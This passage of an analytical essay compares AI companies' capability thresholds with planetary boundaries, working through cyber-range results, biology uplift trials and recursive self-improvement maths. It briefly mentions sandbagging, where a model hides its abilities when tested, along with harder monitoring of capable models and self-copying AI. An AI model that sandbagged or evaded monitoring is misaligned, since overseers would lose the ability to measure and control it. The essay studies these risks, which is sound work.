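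The earlier example shows why they are cautious. Suppose the risk threshold is one extra attack every 20 years. With 100 would-be attackers, a model could raise novices' chances of success sixfold before breaking that limit. With 1,000 it could raise them by half, and with 10,000 by only 5 per cent. Nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of 100, so the same risk threshold is compatible with very different capability thresholds. Developers can apply a capability threshold day to day without this calculation, but whoever set it still made some assumption about the number of attackers. Writing down the risk threshold would at least let outsiders question that assumption.

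Developers have taken some steps toward estimating risk. Anthropic (2026) describes its new Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all the models it has released, and OpenAI says the cyberattack tiers in its 2026 document include risk estimates.

### A doubling, a fifth and a guess at the next word

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest example of a cutoff among these limits. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that researchers would become twice as productive or that AI abilities as a whole would improve twice as fast. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the latter.

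Suppose AI progress normally adds 10 points a year to an index of ability, so that a gain of 60 points takes 72 months. The same gain takes about 38 months at 1.9 times the normal pace, 36 at twice the pace, and about 34 at 2.1 times. The time falls gradually, with no sudden change at twice the pace. If faster progress accelerated further progress strongly enough, there could be a tipping point somewhere on this scale, but there is no particular reason for it to be at two.

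OpenAI set its limit at a different point on much the same scale. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement requires developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024, while a doubling of speed would give ten. The two companies use different baselines and don't measure quite the same thing, so the limits can't be compared exactly. Still, one company chose a twofold speedup and the other fivefold, which looks much more like two chosen cutoffs than two estimates of the same physical quantity.

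The cutoff may at least be useful as a limit on pace. If models improve faster than a company can test them and build protections, the limit gives it time to check whether it is keeping up. The right number would then depend on how quickly the company can test models and build protections, which varies by company and over time.

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is a call for industry-wide capability thresholds, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

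perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If it gave three successive pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and the formula does not single out any value as more important than the others.

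Unlike the biological threshold, the perplexity thresholds have no threat model, so nobody has to specify who would do what with a model of perplexity 4. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can still monitor their models, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. This gives the cutoff a purpose but does not establish where on the scale monitoring becomes too weak. The proposal followed a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki had asked developers to agree on which improvements in monitoring should come before each threshold.

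A shared scale also requires laboratories to measure perplexity in the same way. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so two laboratories can get different values for equally good models. Pachocki accepts that the values are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

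### How companies have declared a crossing

Scientists can read from a record when carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm, but AI developers have declared threshold crossings less directly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, in July 2025, it treated the system as being at its High threshold in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. OpenAI has since written that this has been its practice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new threshold.

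On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model that autumn. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold.

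OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and further tests. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and during that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser's protections and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

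These results are strong, but they don't fully match the wording of the threshold, which requires attacks "of all severity levels" on "many" critical systems. The public account describes one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI had to judge that they were representative, and a stricter reader of the threshold could have waited for more examples. Waiting would have made less sense for OpenAI than for a biologist describing a species, because OpenAI already had the model and was deciding how securely to keep it.

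OpenAI also had to use judgement in responding to the crossing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that would end the required halt. At the time, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the update as a future step. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It then announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

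One piece of evidence for those safeguards was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low. Deciding whether safeguards are good enough therefore involves another cutoff, and the public knows less about it than about the capability threshold.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which required it to describe its risks to investors. In an early filing, it warned that it might soon reach its AI research threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a marked acceleration straight away. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this determination on what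 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

In a report dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one document is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The threshold is difficult to apply because it is a limit on a rate. Waiting to observe a year of doubled progress means learning of the crossing a year late, so anyone who wants to act earlier has to rely on a forecast. Anthropic did so, which is the cautious choice, but outsiders have no measurement they can use to check its forecast.

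### Limits that their authors rewrite

AI developers can move a cutoff by editing it, whereas a tipping point moves only when the system changes. Developers have made many such edits. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, changed three times in eighteen months.

| Date | Version | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Carry out complex AI research tasks independently that usually need human expertise |
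| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: fully automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, with progress defined as progress in AI abilities as a whole |

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post from October 2024, describes that month's version, and Anthropic lists later changes on its site. The edits changed both the limit and the control variable, which is the quantity the limit applies to. The focus shifted from mostly what a model can do by itself to how fast the whole field or company moves. The planetary boundary for land changed similarly when scientists switched from measuring cropland to measuring remaining forest.

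On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was increasingly difficult and needed more subjective assessments than it liked. For this reason it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. A company may well replace a threshold that it can no longer test, and Anthropic declared the new one met nine months later. But a lake manager whose instruments became unreliable could not change the point at which the lake tips.

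It can be hard to tell whether an edit clarifies a threshold or raises it, even when both wordings are public. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerned help to moderately resourced teams that already had expert support. The current version concerns a model that could replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, and Anthropic says elsewhere that it revised the threshold to match its threat model more closely. The new threshold could still be higher, because a model might help such a team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists in the world. That model would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

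The promise attached to a threshold can change as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Moving a threshold and weakening the promised response can have the same effect on what a company does, so a reader who follows only the thresholds will miss part of the change.

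Scientists have revised the climate boundary's zone of uncertainty, and an AI developer that never changed a threshold after learning more would be negligent. OpenAI intends its proposed limits to change as confidence in safety techniques increases and people's own abilities grow. This suits a cutoff, because a cutoff depends on what people can cope with, and it makes the reason for each change important. Evidence that an ability does less harm than expected is a good reason to raise a limit, but the arrival of a model that exceeds the limit is not.

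### Part by part against the planetary boundaries

OpenAI says its 2026 document draws on international risk-management standards, new laws, and a proposal by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It does not mention Earth-system science as an influence. The comparison with planetary boundaries is an analogy that fits some parts better than others.

| Part | Planetary boundaries | AI capability thresholds |
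|---|---|---|
| Control variable | A measured quantity, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide | What a model enables someone to do, which testers infer from other tasks |
| Zone of uncertainty | A published range, such as 350 to 450 ppm | Usually no range; companies express doubt about a given model as "cannot rule out" |
| Placement at the cautious end | The boundary is the end of the zone nearest to Holocene conditions | The threshold describes the feared ability itself; caution comes from acting before proof, or from a lower test score that prompts closer study |

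The last row matters because the two thresholds place the safety margin differently. A government that reaches the climate boundary still has some distance left before the most dangerous levels, if the scientists are right. But a developer whose model has reached the biological threshold already has a model that can help novices make a weapon, so the safety margin depends on the company noticing early enough and being willing to act on a suspicion.

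AI developers also have no equivalent of the Holocene, a state with which people are known to cope. OpenAI's 2021 baseline describes what novices could do before present AI systems existed, but not how much more they could do before the danger became unacceptable. The Holocene does not determine how far from it a boundary should be either, so this difference is smaller than it first looks. The High threshold is more like the extinction boundary, a judgement about how far above a baseline is too far, than the climate boundary. Trials that measure uplift could in time supply some of the missing curve.

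The control variable is also harder to measure consistently for AI. Two competent laboratories that measure the carbon dioxide in the same air will get nearly the same number, but a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities. A model that succeeds at a task in 10 per cent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. With a cutoff at 50 per cent, that model is below the line for a team that allows one attempt and above it for a team that allows ten. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of serious underestimates was low.

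OpenAI tries to limit the problem by testing versions of its models that seldom refuse, with the best supporting software available, and it treats the result as a lower bound. A model could even cross a threshold after release, without being changed, if somebody writes better software around it. Unlike carbon dioxide, a model could also behave differently when it is measured, hiding what it can do. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", a model's deliberate underperformance in tests, as a risk it is studying.

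The largest difference is who sets the limit. The scientists behind the planetary boundaries also chose their own numbers, but they gained nothing from a looser one. AI developers define their thresholds, run most of the tests, decide whether a model has crossed, and bear the consequences. This is like letting a fishing fleet estimate the stock and set its own quota. OpenAI, for example, says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt it competitively while it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

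That is a reason for companies to want common limits, and also a reason to doubt that each can be trusted to set its own. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to define how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code goes part of the way by requiring companies to state their tiers, but it lets them choose where the tiers lie. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce such a limit and what role governments would have, as InfoCom reports.

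## Whether capability or risk jumps at the threshold

A model's ability depends on inputs such as its size, its training and the computing time it gets for a task. The harm that a capability threshold should prevent depends in turn on that ability. Either relationship can be steep while the other is smooth. If a model suddenly learned to play good chess, its ability would jump but the harm it did would not. A model that improved steadily at chemistry might do little harm for years, then a lot once it could help with the one step that had stopped most would-be poisoners.

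AI developers define their thresholds by capability, and a jump in either capability or risk would give them a reason to choose one level over another. If both change smoothly, the threshold is a cutoff like a speed limit, and its position depends mostly on how much risk people accept.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling them up, using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training text and more computation. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities do not grow gradually with scale. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, with performance "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" (quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026). *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the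 examples of arithmetic from a few worked examples, which appeared at about 13 billion parameters, and step-by-step reasoning, which appeared at about 100 billion. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, one model could be harmless and the next dangerous, and a limit would have a natural place between them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps might come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of a correct answer is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 3 per cent to 8, 17, 33 and 59, so the early gains hardly show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which a sharp jump in accuracy becomes a smooth curve when researchers instead score the probability a model gives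 to each correct piece of text.

For safety, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. A burglar who knows only four digits of a five-digit code can't open the safe. In that case harm depends on p⁵, where p is the chance of getting each digit right, even if p itself rises smoothly.

The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, using two smooth measures. One was the probability a model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities. With four options, it is 0.75 for a model that gives each option equal probability and 0 for a perfect one. Both measures still began to improve only after the training loss had dropped below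 a certain level.

Training loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI used when it proposed industry-wide thresholds. Du and colleagues' result therefore gives some hope that a perplexity limit could mark a real change in how capability grows. If many dangerous abilities began to improve at the same loss, their total would bend upward there, and a limit could be set at the bend. If each began to improve at its own loss, the total would rise smoothly, as in the example of 100 regions that each collapse at a different pressure. We cannot tell from exam results which of these is true. Even a shared bend would be a change in slope, like many of the dryland thresholds, rather than a jump.

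Lu and colleagues doubted that the abilities were new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). A sudden rise in a test score does not establish any of the assumptions that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists as necessary for a claim of emergence, including that the ability is new, that simpler models lack it and that the model is not relying on memorised text.

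### A steady index and sudden test results

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The index contains something like a jump. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend line for these models starts at 137.3, while the line for older models had reached about 132.6. The gap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate of 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought a one-off gain and a faster trend on three of four measures,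 all three weighted towards programming and mathematics, and no acceleration on the fourth. Developers had also begun to use more computing time per answer and a different style of training in the same months, so the gain came from several new methods together. It coincided with the arrival of those methods, and nothing suggests that it would recur at any particular level of ability.

Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking exercises in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in a system. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Epoch index's trend line rose by about 14 points over the same year, no faster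 than usual. Scores also depend on the test set-up. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, limiting how much text a model can process per task and using simple supporting software lowers success rates, so the results understate what models can do.

Steady progress and sudden scores are compatible. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

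P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1 and θ rises by one unit every three months, the chance of a correct answer stays under 5 per cent while θ is more than three units below b. In the year that θ takes to go from two units below b to two units above it, the chance rises from 12 to 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent. The score on a whole test rises about as sharply if its questions have similar difficulties, and more slowly if their difficulties vary widely.

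The index's straight line also calls for some caution. On a scale like this, each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so steady growth in θ is exponential growth in the odds. The straight line shows only that the best models have advanced without another large jump on at least one reasonable common scale.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Many of the harms that developers fear require many steps to succeed in a row. If a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is p³².

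| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than two percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 20.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The newer Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

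In the simple chain, a model that averages 16 steps has a success rate of about 0.953 at each step, and one that averages 22 has a rate of about 0.976. Halving the errors per step in this way would raise the chance of finishing from 21 to 46 per cent. The actual completion rates were 0 and 30 per cent. With only ten attempts, chance could explain both shortfalls, but since both models did worse than predicted, the later steps may be harder than the early ones.

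AISI reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. In the chain model, going from 3 completions to 6 requires p to rise only from 0.963 to 0.984. The change in completions alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a gain at least this large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

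The models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. More tokens allow retries, which could have a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and has enough tokens for one independent second try. Its success rate at each step rises to 99 per cent, and its chance of finishing rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent, without any change in the model. A failed try does little harm in The Last Ones because AISI included no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a failed try could end the attack.

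None of this is tipping. If testers go back to the older version or cut the budget, the success rate falls back along the same curve it rose on, as in system B of the first example. Succeeding at a step also doesn't make the model better at the next attempt. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a steep curve of test results doesn't establish it.

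### From no successes to all of them

The day after Burnham's remark, AISI published a sharper result from Zero Energy, a harder range it had spent five months building with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

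Tests of narrower skills show a smaller gap between Sol and Astra. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports a rise from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent. On the similar ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5 to 100 per cent.

A long chain could turn modest gains at each step into such a result, but Astra would have to be almost perfectly reliable at every step. Eleven successes out of 11 make it very likely that Astra's true success rate exceeds 76 per cent, which in a 32-step chain would take a success rate above 0.99 at every step. Alternatively, the attack may include one step that Sol could almost never do, in which case Sol's chance of finishing would be close to zero however good it was at the rest.

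AISI's description gives some support to the missing-link explanation. AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and that no earlier range had produced this kind of behaviour (summarised in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A record of where Sol's attempts stopped would help settle the matter. A single new skill would be the better explanation if they all stopped at the same obstacle, and ordinary unreliability would be if they stopped at many different points in the network.

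The result is also a limited guide to real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching, and an error in the router settings gave the models more access than intended. Against better defences, a model would probably need more ability to achieve the same success, but success might still rise just as steeply with ability.

### Sudden changes during training

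Some abrupt changes in AI models are real transitions that occur during training. In the best-known example, grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later learns to solve new ones within a fairly short stretch of further training. Researchers often compare such changes to phase transitions like the freezing of water. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) links recent interest in this comparison to the sudden gains seen in large models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes sharp changes at critical parameter values, with counterparts to the quantities physicists use to describe a change of state.

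The system that changes here is a network in training, and the control variable is usually the amount of training. A capability threshold instead concerns a finished model and the people who might use it. A network could grok addition, which is harmless, while a dangerous skill grew gradually in the same training run.

Even a sudden gain in a dangerous skill would not show how much of the skill is too much. If a model's score on a weapons-related test rose from 1 to 99 per cent in a day of training, it would cross a cutoff of 20 and a cutoff of 80 on the same day, so the choice between them would make little difference in that run. In another run, with other data, the skill might grow slowly and cross the two cutoffs months apart, and the choice would matter more.

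Training dynamics do affect when developers should test. AISI concludes from the two versions of Mythos Preview that notable gains do not always require a new release. A developer that tests only at release could keep a model on its own computers for weeks without knowing that it has a dangerous new skill.

### How ability turns into harm

A smooth rise in ability can still produce a sudden rise in harm, depending on the people who might use the model. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that takes 10 units of skill, and that a model adds h units to whatever each person has. The number who can succeed is

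N(h) = 1,000 × [1 − F(10 − h)]

where F(s) is the share of people whose own skill is below s. The curve is steepest where the most people are just short of success.

In one such group, skill might be spread evenly from 0 to 10. In another, 100 people might be spread evenly over that range while the other 900 all have between 6 and 7 units.

| Help from the model (h) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
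| Able to succeed, first group | 0 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Able to succeed, second group | 0 | 20 | 30 | 940 | 960 | 1,000 |

In the first group, every unit of help adds the same number of potential attackers, as with system A. In the second, nearly all the danger comes between 3 and 4, so a limit just below 3 is easy to justify. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, so a developer that sets a threshold without knowing how skill is distributed among would-be attackers can't tell which curve applies.

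The second group is plausible because many people might share the same gap, such as criminals who can run an attack on a company but can't find new software flaws. A model that filled that gap would help them all at about the same time.

Competition between attackers and defenders can also make the harm curve steep. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. If every company needed 24 hours to find and remove an intruder, an attacker with the first model would usually fail and one with the second would usually succeed. But real companies' response times vary. If some respond within an hour and others only after weeks, each faster model endangers a few more of them, and the total harm rises gradually. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according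 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If many of them followed this advice and reached the same response time, they would be safer, but the harm curve would be steeper.

### A laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that provides some of the most direct evidence on how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and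 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing human cells, the easiest of the three central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. In a statistical model fitted after the trial to pooled data from all five tasks, AI help multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), a range that includes a moderate loss as well as a large gain. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people who are ahead at one step tend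 to be ahead at the next.

In terms of the earlier example, help moved people forward, but few were close enough to the end for it to get them there. The gain was clearest in the cell task, where about half the participants could succeed without AI and many others were presumably close. Would-be attackers may differ from paid students in time, money and determination, so we can't tell from the trial how many of them are just short of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models in some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People might do better with later models or more practice using them.

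*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, found a much larger gain on computer-based tests. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17, making the odds of a correct answer about four times higher. On one set of long virology questions, however, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53 against 0.58). Developers rely partly on written tests to estimate how much AI helps with practical work, but the two studies suggest that a large gain on such tests can come with only a small gain in the laboratory.

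### The data a harm curve would need

The laboratory trial compared two levels of help, none and the best available in 2025. A straight line, an S-curve or a jump would fit two points equally well. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test several levels, for instance models from successive years, with enough people at each level to distinguish real differences from chance variation.

That would take a lot of people. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the real rates were far lower. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main sequence, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 315 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance. A trial with five levels of help would need nearly 1,600 people, each spending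 eight weeks in a laboratory, and the newest of the five models would be out of date by the time it finished.

Ecologists faced similar noise, and their tests usually missed thresholds when different places tipped at different pressures. This blurring matters less for harm from AI. An average over hundreds of lakes can mislead someone managing a single lake, but a developer wants to know the total harm that all possible users could do, so the blurred average is the relevant curve.

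A trial also can't observe the harm itself. If a type of attack happens once in ten years on average and a new model doubles the rate, it would take about 90 years of records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. People who develop biological thresholds will therefore have to keep estimating the harm curve from separate components, such as laboratory success and guesses about intent.

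Cyberattacks are frequent enough that a national agency could count successful intrusions each month and compare them with the ability of the models available to attackers. The curve would be hard to interpret, since defences change and attackers seldom reveal their tools, but it would at least be based on observed harm. The Straits Times mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

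### Is the first complete attack a change of kind?

One could accept all of this and still argue that certain thresholds mark a different kind of ability, which doesn't require finding a jump in a noisy curve. The most plausible candidate is the first model to complete an attack from start to finish without human help. The number of skilled people limits the number of attacks as long as models need a skilled person for even one step, but not once a model can do every step itself.

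If a model does a share s of the work in an attack and an expert does the rest, each expert can carry out 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks as before. In an attack with 32 equal steps, the factor is 2 for a model that does 16 of them, 3.2 for one that does 22, and 32 for one that does 31. When the model does all 32, the expert's time no longer limits the number of attacks. A limit placed at complete automation is less arbitrary than one at 70 per cent of the steps, because this change does not depend on how the model is scored.

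But the expert's working capacity climbs steeply before the landmark. A regulator that waited for the 32nd step would allow a 32-fold increase first. In practice, the number of attacks also would not become unlimited, because something else, such as finding a way into the network, would become the bottleneck first.

Identifying the first complete attack is also difficult, because the same model may finish on one attempt and fail on the next. Which model comes first therefore depends partly on how often testers try the earlier ones. Even a 3 per cent chance of finishing would matter to an attacker who can easily retry, but one whose first mistake alerts a security team would need a far more reliable model.

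What counts as a complete attack also depends on the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by May a later version had become the first to finish Cooling Tower. The Astra models were the first to solve Zero Energy, but even that range began with the attacker already connected to the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports AISI's caveat that a real attacker would still have to get in and avoid or outpace defenders. An NCSC official said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. A range that included such a team might produce another first complete attack.

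OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a test case because OpenAI describes the threat it marks as qualitatively new. OpenAI wrote the definition in 2025, before it had a model close to that level, and placed Astra above the threshold in September 2026. Three months later, Sol never succeeded on AISI's range and Astra never failed, the same division OpenAI had made between the two. According to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), researchers said the findings supported the view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

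This is fairly good evidence that the Critical line lies on a steep part of the curve for attacks of this kind. It is weaker evidence of a qualitative change, because only three models have been compared on the range, all from one company and none with ability between Sol's and Astra's. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If some of them solve it in three or four attempts out of ten, the apparent gap will look more like the steep middle of an ordinary curve.

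## AI thresholds that could rest on self-reinforcing growth

AISI's hacking tests involve no feedback, but two other feared developments do. AI that helps researchers build better AI can speed up the next round of improvement, and AI that managed to copy itself without permission could make copies that also copy themselves. Each process has a tipping point beyond which growth sustains itself instead of dying out. Nobody chose these tipping points, so a developer could in principle base a threshold on one of them, as scientists based the climate boundary partly on evidence about ice sheets.

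### Software that improves software

Economists often measure progress in AI software by how much computation a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If a better method halves that amount, the software level, A, has doubled. The return on research effort, r, is the number of times A doubles when the total effort ever spent on research doubles. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further gain takes more effort, and the faster this happens, the lower r is. At r = 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold to double A.

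While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run at once, so the effort spent each month is proportional to A. Since A is also proportional to total effort raised to the power r, the software's percentage growth rate is

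(dA/dt) ÷ A = K × A^(1 − 1/r)

where K sets the initial speed. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8 and 0.87 times as long when r is 1.25. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes more than two years at r = 0.8, six months at r = 1 and less than two months at r = 1.25. In the last case the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years, so it must fail at some point, because software cannot become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, treat the distance to that limit as a separate quantity in their model of such a run-up.

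The behaviour changes at r = 1, but r describes how fast ideas run out, not a level of ability that a model could reach. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress would still slow down if r were below 1, even if AI did all the research. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily bring an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

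If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham's team assumes that effort triples each year, because staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also collect estimates of software progress, which vary widely. The table converts each estimate into a value of r, assuming the same tripling of effort.

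| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 | The same |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

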